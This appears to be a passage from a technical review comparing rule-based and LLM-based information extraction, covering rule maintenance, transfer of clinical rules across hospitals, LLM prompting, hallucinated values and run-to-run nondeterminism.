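Developers also edit rules in bulk to adapt a general-purpose set to a particular kind of text. In *Domain Adaptation of Rule-Based Annotators for Named-Entity Recognition Tasks*, Chiticariu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2010) adapted a set of 403 SystemT rules for people, organisations and locations to three text collections. The work took eight person-weeks in all.

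| Collection | Rules added | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003 (Reuters news stories) | 590 | 64.15 | 91.77 |
| Enron (emails about meetings) | 33 | 76.53 | 85.29 |
| ACE 2005 (broadcasts and newswire) | 261 | 57.32 | 88.95 |

The adapted rules outperformed the best machine-learning results then published for CoNLL 2003 and Enron. *Towards Efficient Named-Entity Rule Induction for Customizability* (Nagesh, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2012) lists a similar gain for the GATE toolkit, from 57.8 to 82.2 on an earlier news collection. That project took longer, requiring six weeks followed by six months of tuning, according to Chiticariu and colleagues.

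Part of the 28-point rise from 64 to 92 came from extending the rules to new types of entity rather than from repairing errors. More than half of the organisations in CoNLL 2003 are sports teams, which the generic rules were never meant to find. The 149 rules that covered missing types of entity raised recall for organisations by 36 points on the test texts. This is good evidence that developers can change which entities a rule-based extractor finds.

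The biggest group of additions, 431 rules, came from patterns and names that the developers noticed in the texts, such as lists of players. These rules are closer to repairs, and they raised F1 for people by 22 points, mostly by improving recall. Chiticariu and colleagues found that the gain came from many small improvements, though a few rules made a large difference on their own.

Five of the 590 rules show how an edit for one type of entity affects another. In sports reports, "New York" often means the team, and CoNLL 2003 counts it as an organisation. The new rules identify sports reports by their titles and label the names of cities, counties and states in them as organisations, unless the name follows a word such as "in" or "at". An existing rule then discards every location that overlaps an organisation. On the test texts, F1 for organisations rose by 14 points and precision for locations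 by almost 8, but recall for locations fell by 1.2 points, evidently because the rules labelled a few genuine places as organisations.

Most developers would accept that exchange, but it does not fit the claim by Nagesh and colleagues that one can refine rules "without affecting other correct results". They offer no measurement to support this claim. Rules let developers check for such effects and sometimes predict them, but do not guarantee that they won't occur.

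### Editing rules that a neural network applies

All the rules edited so far either match a text or do not. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Vacareanu, Alam and colleagues (2024) tried to make rules cope with new wording by letting a neural network decide when a rule is close enough to a sentence. They also tested whether people could still edit such rules. They call rules that allow local edits "pliable", a term they credit to Dayne Freitag, who analysed the solar rules.

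The system receives a sentence with two marked entities and decides which relation, if any, holds between them. It makes rules from example sentences by keeping the shortest grammatical path between the two entities. For example, "Bill Gates founded Microsoft" yields a rule that matches a person as the subject of "founded" and an organisation as its object. This rule does not match "Bill Gates is the founder of Microsoft". When no rule matches exactly, the system turns the rules and the sentence into embeddings, scores how similar they are, and counts a score above a set threshold as a match.

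The researchers trained the network on about 5.6 million pairs of rules and sentences, none labelled by people. They made most of the pairs by deriving a rule from a sentence in a large collection. For the remaining 1.6 million, ChatGPT paraphrased the sentence so that the network would learn not to depend on the exact wording.

The main test was Few-Shot TACRED, in which a system sees only one or five examples of each relation.

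| Matching method | Precision, recall and F1 with one example | Precision, recall and F1 with five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exact only | 51.4 / 2.9 / 5.6 | 45.9 / 10.8 / 17.5 |
| Neural only | 33.5 / 19.7 / 24.8 | 51.7 / 26.0 / 34.6 |
| Exact, then neural | 32.5 / 19.7 / 24.5 | 44.7 / 28.1 / 34.5 |

The best earlier neural system had a reported F1 of 12.4 with one example and 30.0 with five. On a second dataset, made from *New York Times* articles, the combined method scored slightly higher than that system with five examples but much lower with one (16.8 against 29.0).

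Trying exact matches first did not improve F1, but it lets a developer fully trace the answers that exact matching produces. With one example, these are only about 15% of the correct answers. The rest depend on the network, and a developer can trace them only as far as a similarity score.

The editing test used the relation between an organisation and its parent organisation, on which the system did badly. Two experts each had up to two hours to add, change and delete rules, and nobody retrained the network. Both experts added 12 rules. One also changed 6 and deleted 16, while the other changed 3 and deleted 28.

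| Rules | F1 at the original threshold | F1 at the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Edited by expert 1 | 19.4 | 31.8 |
| Edited by expert 2 | 19.8 | 34.0 |

The stricter threshold is 0.1 higher and applies only to this relation. Vacareanu and colleagues introduced it because the experts' rules were more general than the automatic ones. An automatic rule might require the words "taken", "operating" and "brandname", which few sentences resemble. An expert's rule for "subsidiary of" resembles many more sentences, so the old threshold accepted too many matches.

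The larger gain is hard to interpret. The paper gives the unedited rules the same score in both columns, 15.57 with a margin of 1.39, and does not say whether they were rescored at the stricter threshold. The identical figures suggest they were not, because a stricter threshold would normally remove some matches and change the score. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise to 31.8 and 34.0 came from the experts' rules and how much from the threshold. The unedited rules might have done better at the stricter threshold, or worse, since their scores were already low. Only the gain of about four points at the original threshold clearly comes from the edits. The abstract reports only this gain, as a relative improvement of up to 26%.

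The paper also states several times that the edits did no harm to other relations, but it gives no figures for those relations. The claim has some support, since both the edited rules and the new threshold concerned a single relation. However, the system chooses between five relations for each sentence, so a more general rule for parent organisations could make it assign that relation to sentences that belong to another. Such errors would also lower the score for parent organisations, so the gain there suggests that they did not occur on a large scale. The other relations' scores before and after the edits would have shown whether those relations were harmed.

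Neural matching makes it harder to foresee what an edit will do. The network gives a rule about someone's "son" a similarity of 0.83 to a sentence that calls Sofia Coppola the "daughter" of Francis Ford Coppola. The researchers wanted this flexibility, but it means that editing a rule also changes the scores of many sentences that don't match its wording. The developer can still compare the old and new outputs on a large collection, but can no longer narrow down which outputs to check just by reading the rule.

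The network in this study had only about 350 million parameters. *RuleChef* instead uses an LLM to revise the rules in response to written feedback.

### Maintaining large rule sets

The best-documented maintenance problem comes from XCON, a rule-based program that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure computer systems, not to extract information. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 3,100 rules a year, or twelve every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, for its successor. Wright (1993) describes XCON's most serious drawback as the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid.

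Rules caused only part of this. DEC estimated that 40–50% of the product knowledge in the system changed each year, so any program that did the same job would have needed constant updates. XCON's rules could also change the stored data that determined which rule ran next, which made side effects harder to follow than in a language like AQL. An extractor for a stable kind of document, such as court decisions with a fixed numbering system, should need far less work.

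Rule-based extractors can grow quickly. The adapted CoNLL 2003 extractor had nearly 1,000 rules, and about 60% of the added rules discarded, trimmed or merged what other rules had found. These rules are the most likely to spread the effects of an edit, because they act on the output of earlier rules. Adapting a common core to several domains adds work, because each correction to the core must then be tested in every version.

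Small amounts of breakage also add up. Suppose each edit breaks one correct output in a thousand and nobody notices. After 100 edits, about 90% of the originally correct outputs would still be correct, and after 1,000 edits only 37%. A test set with 68 correct claims would reveal the damage from any one edit only about 7% of the time. Real breakage is less regular, and developers do notice some of it, but a team that edits rules every day needs a much larger regression test than one that edits them twice a year.

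Nagesh and colleagues propose a simple measure of how complicated a rule set is. They add up the inputs of each rule, which are the other rules or the text that it draws on. A nine-rule extractor for people's names scores 15, not counting the rules for organisations that it also uses. They acknowledge that the measure is crude. It treats a list of ten words and a list of ten thousand as equally complex, and it ignores the conditions that a rule imposes on its inputs. But unlike the number of rules, it reflects how many connections an edit could spread along.

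Like DEC, Chiticariu and colleagues at IBM responded to the difficulty by designing a new language. NERL, which they created for the adaptation project, has ready-made statements for common operations on names. Discarding a location because of the two words before it takes one statement in NERL, two in AQL and a block of Java code in JAPE. Shorter rules are easier to read and edit, but the team found that writing them was still slow. To add a filter, a developer had to study several wrong entries, work out how the rules had produced them, decide which intermediate result to filter, and choose the words and the amount of context to test. Developers usually had to try several combinations before one worked.

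## How rules and LLMs handle wording nobody anticipated

A developer can fix a rule only after finding wording that it mishandles, and new documents keep introducing wording that nobody has seen before. *Decoding substance use disorder severity from clinical notes* (Mahbub, Dams and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the ways clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs record a patient's alcohol or drug problem and its severity, including "severe etoh use d/o", "moderate caffeine use do" and "marijuana user (in remission)". A rule-based extractor finds these only if its patterns cover each abbreviation and phrasing, whereas an LLM extractor often needs only a general description of what to look for.

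### Why rules fail on new wording

The table shows five reasons a rule can fail. The missing-unit example is invented. The others come from Mahbub and colleagues and from *Development and evaluation of an interoperable natural language processing system* (Chapman, Peterson and colleagues, 2022), which presents rules for detecting diagnoses of pneumonia ("pna" in some notes).

| Cause | Text | What the rule expects |
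|---|---|---|
| Unlisted word | "severe etoh use d/o" | "alcohol" and "disorder" |
| Unlisted structure | "cocaine [] mild (2-3); [] moderate (4-5); [x] severe" | A severity, then a substance |
| Related facts far apart | "mild basilar opacities" in one section, "likely atelectasis" in another | A shadow on the lung and its explanation in one sentence |
| Missing unit | "the mass now measures 45" | A number followed by "mm" or "cm" |
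| Negation or context | "Chest x-ray was negative pna" | "was negative" after the thing it denies |

An unlisted word is the easiest of these problems to fix, but a list may never be complete. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* used a list of phrases such as "multiple hospitals" and "multisite" to find devices that manufacturers had tested at more than one site. A summary that only named three hospitals would have matched none of the phrases. The phrase search gave the same answer as human readers 72% of the time, compared with 94% for an LLM.

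A parser can reduce several sentence structures to one grammatical relation, but only if it parses them correctly. *Measurement Context Extraction from Text* (2017) describes a rule-based system for extracting measurements and attributes a significant share of its misses to wrong parses. The system did better on *New York Times* articles than on scientific papers. News sentences are simpler, and the parser's training data contained many newswire stories and few scientific abstracts.

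Distance between words is a particular problem for rules that detect negation. *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* points out that the rule-based tools NegEx and NegBio split a text into separate sentences, so nothing in one sentence can change how they label a finding in the next. Letting a rule search the whole document would solve this, but the rule would also link many values to the wrong label.

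Dropping the requirement for a unit causes a similar problem, because a rule that matches any number also matches ages, dates and doses. *Extracting Critical Information from Unstructured Clinicians' Notes Data to Identify Dementia Severity* describes rules that covered the common formats for cognitive test scores, such as a number followed by "/30". When the researchers also tried to cover every unusual case, the rules captured a lot of irrelevant text.

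A rule can give the wrong result even on familiar words when they appear in a different kind of document. In an emergency doctor's plan, "rule out pneumonia" means the doctor considers pneumonia likely enough to investigate, and Chapman and colleagues count it as a possible diagnosis. In a radiology report, the same phrase only gives the reason for the scan.

### How coverage multiplies

A rule assembled from parts finds an entry only when every part matches, so the gaps in each part multiply. Suppose that reports of tumour size use five verbs, four sentence structures and three formats for the value, and that a developer's rules cover three of the verbs, three of the structures and two of the formats. If all 60 combinations are equally likely, the rules cover

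3/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 18/60 = 30%

of them, although they cover at least 60% of the options for each part. Adding a fourth verb raises the total to 40%. Even if the developer added every missing verb and structure, the rules would still miss a third of the combinations because of the missing value format.

In practice, some options are more common than others, which helps rule writers. If their rules cover the options used 90% of the time in each of the three parts, and doctors choose the parts independently, the rules find 0.9³, or 73%, of the entries. If doctors at another hospital use those options only 70% of the time, the same rules find 0.7³, or 34%.

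Once a developer has written rules for the common wordings, the remaining ones are rare, so each new rule finds less. *I still have Time(s)* (2022) extended HeidelTime, a rule-based system that finds dates and times, with German expressions such as *Vorjahr* ("previous year") and *Wintermonate* ("winter months"). The extended system found 4,458 more expressions than the original, a gain of 8.5%.

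### Moving rules to other hospitals, genres and periods

Several studies have measured how well rules work on texts other than those used to develop them. NegEx uses lists of phrases, such as "no", to decide whether a note affirms or denies a finding. Wu, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Negation's Not Solved*, ran it unchanged on four collections of medical text. They supplied the terms to be judged, so that any errors would be about negation alone. F1 was 95.3 on NegEx's own test set, which came from the same medical centre as the reports used to develop it. It was 82.1, 71.3 and 62.3 on the other three collections, although the lowest score is based on only 48 negated terms.

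Some of this loss comes from differing definitions of negation, not from unfamiliar wording. The collection on which NegEx scored 82.1 counts "afebrile" (without fever) as a negated finding, whereas the other three require a separate word such as "no". Terms with a built-in negation make up about 8% of the negated terms in that collection. If NegEx had missed all of them and made no other mistake, its F1 would still have been about 96, so most of the fall must have other causes. Statistical classifiers also often lost accuracy when Wu and colleagues trained them on one collection and tested them on another.

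Precision can vary widely within one type of document. According to *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text*, NegEx averaged 97% precision on ten types of clinical text, but on pathology reports its precision ranged from 19% to 84%, depending on the section.

Chapman and colleagues wrote 782 rules for VA notes, tested them unchanged on University of Utah notes, and then added 34 rules for those notes. This table gives the F1 scores, each based on 100 notes.

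| Type of note | VA | Utah, rules unchanged | Utah, 34 rules added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 87.1 | 89.3 | 91.7 |
| Radiology | 82.0 | 87.9 | 93.1 |
| Discharge summary | 90.1 | 76.8 | 83.4 |

The rules for emergency and radiology notes transferred without loss. On discharge summaries, precision fell from 88.3% to 65.5% while recall barely changed, so the unfamiliar notes mainly led to wrong entries. With Grishman's patterns in 1995, precision had held and recall had fallen. Utah's summaries gave longer accounts of the hospital stay, and the rules often mistook a diagnosis that doctors had considered early on for the final one. Most of the added rules covered section headings that VA notes did not use. The additions corrected 16 of the 47 errors at Utah and caused no new ones, but confusion between early and final diagnoses remained common.

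Other rules have lost far more. *Extracting actionable information from microtexts* (2020) tested hand-written rules for finding tweets on four topics after a disaster. On a second collection of tweets, recall fell from 78% to 24% for one topic and from 48% to 8% for another. For the other two topics, where recall was low to begin with, it rose from 13% to 30% and from 20% to 24%.

Adapting rules to a new genre may require changing their method as well as adding words. To date "two days later", a system needs a date to count from. *Normalization of Relative and Incomplete Temporal Expressions in Clinical Narratives* (2015) describes earlier rules that counted from the date of writing for news, text messages and scientific texts, and from the last date mentioned for historical narratives, but these strategies did not suit clinical notes.

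Adapting rules to a new site can also mean writing many more of them. In *Development and assessment of a natural language processing model*, Hatef, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2022) searched the notes of three US health systems for patients without stable housing. Their 47 patterns at Johns Hopkins grew to 230 at Kaiser Permanente Southern California. Precision ranged from 45% to 100% across the three systems, but this does not show how well the rules transferred, because two sites checked the results against patients' questionnaire answers and the third against a review of the medical records.

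The hardest part of moving an extraction system to a new hospital may be finding the right documents. *Evaluation of the portability of computable phenotypes with natural language processing* reports that hospitals had to work out which of their local document types counted as "radiology notes". At one site, many relevant dermatology records existed only on paper.

Rules transfer best when the subject is narrow and the documents are alike. *A validated natural language processing algorithm for brain imaging phenotypes* found that, after modest tuning, rules for brain-scan reports did about as well on a second British dataset as on the first. The rules' developers expected to need a new word list for any other part of the body.

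There is less evidence about changes over time. FASTUS lost little accuracy on texts from a different period. *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval* cites a study of two Mayo Clinic sites that changed their record system. The structure of the notes differed between systems, which significantly affected how well language-processing models transferred. Replacing the software can therefore change the text even when the same doctors treat the same kinds of patients.

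Scores from the hospital where the rules were written tend to be too high for another reason. *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records* used a word list refined on notes from the same hospital group that supplied its test set, and it cautions that the rules' score may be an optimistic upper bound.

### How an LLM extractor processes a text

An LLM extractor works from a prompt, the text sent to the model. In *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) built each prompt from five parts. The table shows an invented example.

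| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Extract each substance use disorder that the clinician has diagnosed. Ignore past problems. |
| Fields and permitted values | Substance: the common name of the drug. Severity: mild, moderate, severe or null (not stated). Evidence: the exact words in the note. |
| Output format | One JSON object for each diagnosis |
| Worked example | "moderate caffeine use do" gives substance "caffeine", severity "moderate" |
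| Text | "severe etoh use d/o" |

JSON is a standard format of field names and values that programs can read directly. The reply should look like this:

`{"substance": "alcohol", "severity": "severe", "evidence": "severe etoh use d/o"}`

An LLM writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software selects a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Nothing in this process ensures that the reply follows the requested format. In *Privacy-preserving augmentation of structured telehealth activity data in diabetes patients*, researchers told a Mistral model to return only pairs of field names and values, but it occasionally added explanations.

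With constrained decoding, the software rules out every token that would break the schema before it selects the next one. If the permitted severities are "mild", "moderate", "severe" and null, the model cannot output "quite bad" or add a comment after the closing bracket.

Enforcing a schema guarantees the form of an answer but not its truth, and a badly designed schema can cause errors. If the schema requires a tumour size in millimetres and does not allow null, the model must produce a number even when the report gives no size.

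Ordinary code can then check the reply, for example by confirming that a date exists or that the quoted evidence occurs in the text. Mahbub and colleagues kept only answers that named the right substance and included a phrase such as "use disorder" or "dependence". They also compared each answer with the note to reduce invented diagnoses.

### Why the model matches paraphrases that nobody listed

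Most of an LLM's ability to handle new wording comes from pretraining. A training program has the model predict missing or upcoming tokens in a huge collection of text and adjusts the model's parameters to make the right tokens more probable. Clinicians use "etoh" in the same contexts as "alcohol", and "d/o" in the same contexts as "disorder", so a model that predicts such text well tends to represent the terms in each pair similarly, without anyone specifying that they are equivalent.

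The prompt then directs this general ability to one task. In-context learning is a model's ability to perform a task from the instructions and examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Researchers call a prompt without examples zero-shot and one with a few examples few-shot.

A simple rule that looks for a severity word, then "alcohol", then "use disorder" would miss the note that reads "severe etoh use d/o". It matches "severe" but fails at "etoh", and if the developer adds "etoh", it fails at "d/o". Mahbub and colleagues asked Flan-T5, an open model from Google, to extract the reference to an alcohol use disorder diagnosis and any relevant information around it. The model returned "severe etoh use d/o", though the prompt contained neither abbreviation.

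Mahbub and colleagues wrote better rules than this simple one for their comparison. Those rules beat the model on alcohol, which clinicians usually call "alcohol" or "ETOH". The model did better in seven of the eleven substance categories. Opioids, for instance, appear in notes under many names, such as heroin, Vicodin and kratom. This fits the coverage arithmetic, since a short list of terms is enough when clinicians use few names for a substance.

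In zero-shot extraction, a plain request for the severity of the patient's alcohol use disorder often failed, so the researchers used 57 annotated notes to develop the prompt, revising it up to ten times.

### Results with few or no examples

Examples in the prompt usually help. Han and colleagues asked GPT-4, now an old model, to find the features that customers discuss in reviews. Adding examples raised F1 from 46 to 53 for laptops and from 65 to 74 for restaurants. The best systems trained on labelled reviews scored 85 for laptops and 87 for restaurants. GPT-4 matched or beat the trained systems on a few simpler tasks, such as judging whether a comment on a given feature was positive.

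A small model can also do well without examples when the question depends on context. *Large Language Model Approach for Zero-Shot Information Extraction and Clustering* (Yamagishi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) used a model with seven billion parameters to extract tumour details from 135 Japanese radiology reports. The model correctly identified the side and region of the lung in 83% of the reports, against 34% for rules that often failed when a report mentioned several parts of the body.

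*Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar et al., November 2026) reports the broadest recent test, a benchmark of 46 LLMs on 380 notes from two US medical centres. For every note, the researchers asked each model whether the patient had each of 29 conditions, such as diabetes or hypertension. That makes 11,020 questions per model, all with the same zero-shot prompt. The table gives results for five of the models, with the last two columns calculated from precision and recall.

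| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | Missed per 100 true conditions | Wrongly added per 100 true conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.6% | 69.7% | 72.5 | 24 | 33 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 68.5% | 76.7% | 72.4 | 32 | 21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 66.7% | 78.8% | 72.2 | 33 | 18 |
| GPT-4 | 60.9% | 83.1% | 70.3 | 39 | 12 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 15.1% | 26.3 | 0 | 562 |

The smallest model answered yes to almost every question, so its precision of 15% is the share of questions for which yes was correct. The four larger models have similar F1 scores but make different mistakes. Llama 3.3 added nearly three times as many false conditions as GPT-4 but missed far fewer true ones. A hospital looking for study candidates might prefer Llama, because staff can remove unsuitable candidates later. If nobody will check the entries, GPT-4 would be safer.

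Accuracy also varied greatly between conditions. The Claude and GPT models averaged an F1 of about 93 on hypertension. On drug abuse they averaged about 77, compared with 12 for the Llama family and 18 for the Qwen family, although the notes contained only nine true cases of drug abuse. A model's overall score is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on a particular field.

These scores probably understate what an LLM extractor could achieve by the end of 2026. The newest Claude model in the study dates from October 2024. Nobody adapted the prompt to individual models or conditions, and some apparent mistakes may be errors in the reference labels. A medical student labelled one centre's notes and a first-year radiology resident labelled the other's. A senior radiologist supervised them and made spot checks, but no two people labelled the same note independently. Newer models did not always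 score higher than older ones. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 67.9, below its predecessor's 72.4, because it missed more conditions.

LLM extractors can also lose accuracy on new documents. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, from October 2026, describes LLM agents that find harmful immune reactions in clinical notes. Over three months in 2025, the system's F1 on 884 new notes was 0.76, lower than in tests on past notes. The researchers attribute this to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of cases. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* tested models fine-tuned on labelled notes to assign diagnosis codes. One of them, BioMistral, scored 0.754 in live use at one hospital and 0.620 at another with a different documentation style.

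### Values that the text does not contain

A rule that copies words from the text can pick the wrong number, but it cannot make one up. An LLM can hallucinate a number because it produces a probable continuation of its prompt, and "45 mm" is a probable tumour size even if the radiologist did not measure the tumour.

Yamagishi and colleagues found this error in 22 of their Japanese reports, where the LLM invented a tumour size that the report did not give. Their rules invented no sizes, but they left the field blank in 39 reports that did give one. The two methods still had similar overall accuracy for size (73% and 69%). Anyone who looks at the database can see a blank field, but an invented size is a silent error, a wrong entry presented as valid.

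An LLM can be highly accurate and still hallucinate. *Approaches for extracting daily dosage from free-text prescription signatures* reports that an LLM scored high on working out daily doses of heart medication, but lists hallucinated values among the model's weaknesses.

The model may also combine words from a note into a false statement. One note that Mahbub and colleagues examined listed "alcohol use disorder, unspecified" and, on the next line, "severe cocaine use disorder". The model returned "severe alcohol use disorder". Every word in that answer appears in the note, so a program that only looks for invented words would accept it. Requiring an exact quotation as evidence would help, since the full phrase does not appear in the note. But an exact quotation can still be the wrong evidence, for example if it comes from a list of past problems.

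LLMs can make other errors more often than they hallucinate. Han and colleagues sorted the errors of OpenAI's models into seven types, including text that did not occur in the source. In most cases, more than 60% of the errors were either entries the model had missed or entries it had found in the text but the annotators had not marked. Some of the unmarked entries may have been correct, so the researchers questioned the quality of the annotations.

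### Long documents, other languages and familiar test data

Every LLM can process only a limited amount of text at once. Flan-T5's limit was 512 tokens, including the prompt, while the longest VA note had 10,719. Mahbub and colleagues therefore split long notes into overlapping pieces, asked the same question about each, and selected one of the answers. If a diagnosis is in one piece and the statement that it no longer applies is in another, the model never processes the two together.

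Later models accept much longer texts, but a text can still exceed the limit. In the 46-model benchmark, three notes were too long for GPT-4, so it left 87 questions unanswered. Length did not otherwise reduce accuracy. The open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did better on longer notes, perhaps because these repeat information or state it more explicitly. This result contradicts earlier work, and Mukherjee and colleagues call for further investigation.

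Because the ability to match paraphrases comes from pretraining, it should be weaker in languages with little text to train on, though none of the studies here tested this directly. Yamagishi and colleagues chose a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained further on Japanese text, even though Japanese is not a rare language. Rules also have to be adapted to each language with new word lists, as NegEx was for Swedish, but a few fluent speakers can write those lists much faster than anyone can produce a large collection of text for pretraining.

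A model can also look better at handling new wording than it is if it saw the test documents during training, because it may partly remember them. In the 46-model benchmark, 200 of the 380 notes came from a publicly available collection, and Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have trained on it. When they adjusted for the source of each note, the effects of model family, size and release date stayed the same. This supports their comparisons between models, but all the scores could still be somewhat too high. Notes written after a model's release would give a cleaner test, because the model cannot have trained on them.

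### New wording and new definitions

A system that generalises to new wording for the same information may not generalise to a new definition of the information it should extract. An LLM will usually connect "afebrile" with the absence of fever, even if the word is not in the prompt. But whether it should record "fever" as a negated finding depends on the project's conventions, which the clinical note does not contain.

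Many apparent failures of LLMs are of this kind. Mahbub and colleagues wanted only diagnoses that the clinician was currently making, but the model sometimes included conditions from lists of past problems. In the 46-model benchmark, the prompt gave no instructions for handling conditions that belonged only to the patient's history. Han and colleagues found that GPT-4 often returned a longer phrase than the annotators had marked, for instance with an extra adjective, and introduced a more lenient way to score such answers. The systems that did better had trained on labelled examples, which follow the annotators' conventions. A few examples in a prompt can convey some of these conventions, which may be one reason examples raised GPT-4's scores.

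A rule-based system can be easy to adapt to a new definition if it already records the relevant distinction. Chapman and colleagues counted both definite and possible diagnoses of pneumonia as positive. Their rules label uncertain mentions, so a hospital that wanted only definite diagnoses could exclude those mentions.

An LLM is easier to adapt than rules when the new definition covers a different subject. Rules for another disease or drug need new lists of names and phrases, while a prompt may need only a new description. Mahbub and colleagues revised their prompt for alcohol up to ten times, then adapted it to ten other categories of substance with minimal changes. On notes that contained a relevant diagnosis, the F1 for exact matches was 62 for alcohol and between 40 and 67 for the other categories.

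## Finding the cause of an LLM extractor's error

When a rule-based extractor returns a wrong entry, a developer can follow the entry's lineage to the rules and words that produced it. An LLM extractor leaves no such record. The model computes every token of its reply from the whole prompt, using up to hundreds of billions of parameters, so the developer has to investigate to find the cause.

Suppose a hospital's extractor makes the same mistake as Mahbub and colleagues' model. From a note that lists "alcohol use disorder, unspecified" and, on the next line, "severe cocaine use disorder", it stores this entry:

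`{"substance": "alcohol", "severity": "severe"}`

The model may have attached "severe" to the wrong substance. But the program that prepared the note may have garbled it, an example in the prompt may have made the model more likely to answer "severe", or the same request might have produced the right answer if sent again. A developer can check these possibilities one by one, starting with the easiest.

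### The code around the model

The quickest check is to read the model's input and output. This takes minutes if the system stores the full prompt, the raw reply and the final entry for every document. Otherwise the developer has to send the request again, and may get a different reply.

| Part | How it can cause an error | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Text conversion | A two-column page comes out with its lines mixed together | The note as it appears in the prompt |
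| Splitting | A cut separates a diagnosis from its severity | The start and end of each piece |
| Truncation | The end of a long note never reaches the model | The last words of the prompt |
| Validation | Code discards or alters a correct reply | The raw reply beside the stored entry |
| Merging | Code combines replies about different pieces | The raw reply for each piece |

Suppose the system splits the note between its two lines. The model returns alcohol with no severity for the first line and severe cocaine use disorder for the second. Both outputs are correct, but if the code merges them by keeping the first substance and the highest severity, the database records a severe alcohol use disorder.

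Validation can also cause missing entries. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) checked every reply against a schema and excluded those that failed. Excluding them is reasonable in a study, but doing so in a hospital database would leave gaps that look as if the model had found nothing.

Format settings can cause failures too. *TimeTox* (2026) describes a system that reads clinical trial protocols and counts the days on which patients would need healthcare. Its developers tried forcing the model to reply in JSON at a temperature of 0, where the software always picks the most probable token. The model occasionally produced malformed replies, so the developers raised the temperature to 0.1, which allows a little randomness in the choice.

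The cause of an LLM extractor's error is sometimes visible in its prompt. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek V3 to divide Italian tax-court judgments into legal issues and list the laws and cases that the judge cited on each. Two tax-law experts checked the results on 50 judgments. The model rarely invented an issue, but it missed 30% of those on one expert's list and 18% of those on the other's. The prompt asked for the main issues, "typically one or two", while the experts found about two per judgment and sometimes more. Piccioli and colleagues chose this wording to raise precision, accepting lower recall. A developer who inherited the system could find this likely cause of the omissions by reading the prompt.

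### Running the same request again

If the prompt was correct and the raw reply is wrong, the developer can send the same request several more times. An error that returns every time has a stable cause, while one that appears in only one run out of ten suggests the model was close to giving a different answer.

Commercial LLM services do not guarantee identical replies to the same request, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation to rounding. Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The same request can therefore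 produce slightly different token probabilities at busy and quiet times. This usually does not affect the reply, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model selects, and every later token depends on that choice.

The lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab used code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

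In a separate test with a smaller model, the lab's deterministic code took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its own version. A hospital that runs an open-weight model can choose to accept slower output in return for determinism, but one that buys access to a commercial model depends on what the provider offers. Providers may also send identical requests to different kinds of hardware, which *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) lists as another source of variation.

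How much this matters depends on the task. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting* used LLMs to find names and other identifying details in clinical notes. Over five runs of one configuration at temperature 0, F1 had a standard deviation of only 0.005. Piccioli and colleagues found far more variation when they ran their legal extractor twice with the same settings. The table gives the agreement, measured as F1, between different pairs of outputs.

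| Who or what is compared | Legal issues | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 88.1 | 97.1 |
| The model and each expert | 72.7–83.6 | 73.8–74.8 |
| Two runs of the model | 78.3 | 73.2 |

Two runs of the model disagreed with each other about as much as the model disagreed with the experts. For 7 of the 63 issues that both runs found, the runs had no citations in common. Piccioli and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the gap between model and experts is due to chance rather than a consistent difference in judgement. The finished system probably varies less, because they compared the runs before removing invented citations, which differ from run to run.

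The two studies also measured different things. F1 can stay stable while individual entries change. The configuration for identifying details missed about 32 of 1,758 in an average run, and the scores don't show whether it missed the same 32 each time. The tasks differed too, since it is easier to recognise a patient's name than to decide which citations settled a legal issue. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) found a similar pattern within one task, when DeepSeek answered the same 44 questions about a scientific paper eight times. On a scale where 1 means identical, the answers had an average similarity of 0.92 for factual questions, such as the publication reference, and 0.66 overall.

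Token probabilities can show how close a decision was, though not whether it was correct, without the developer having to rerun the model many times. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these probabilities vary negligibly between runs when they are near 0 or 1, and significantly when they are between about 0.2 and 0.8. If the model gave "severe" a probability of 0.98, the developer should look for a stable cause. If it gave "severe" 0.52 and null 0.45, a small disturbance could have decided the answer.

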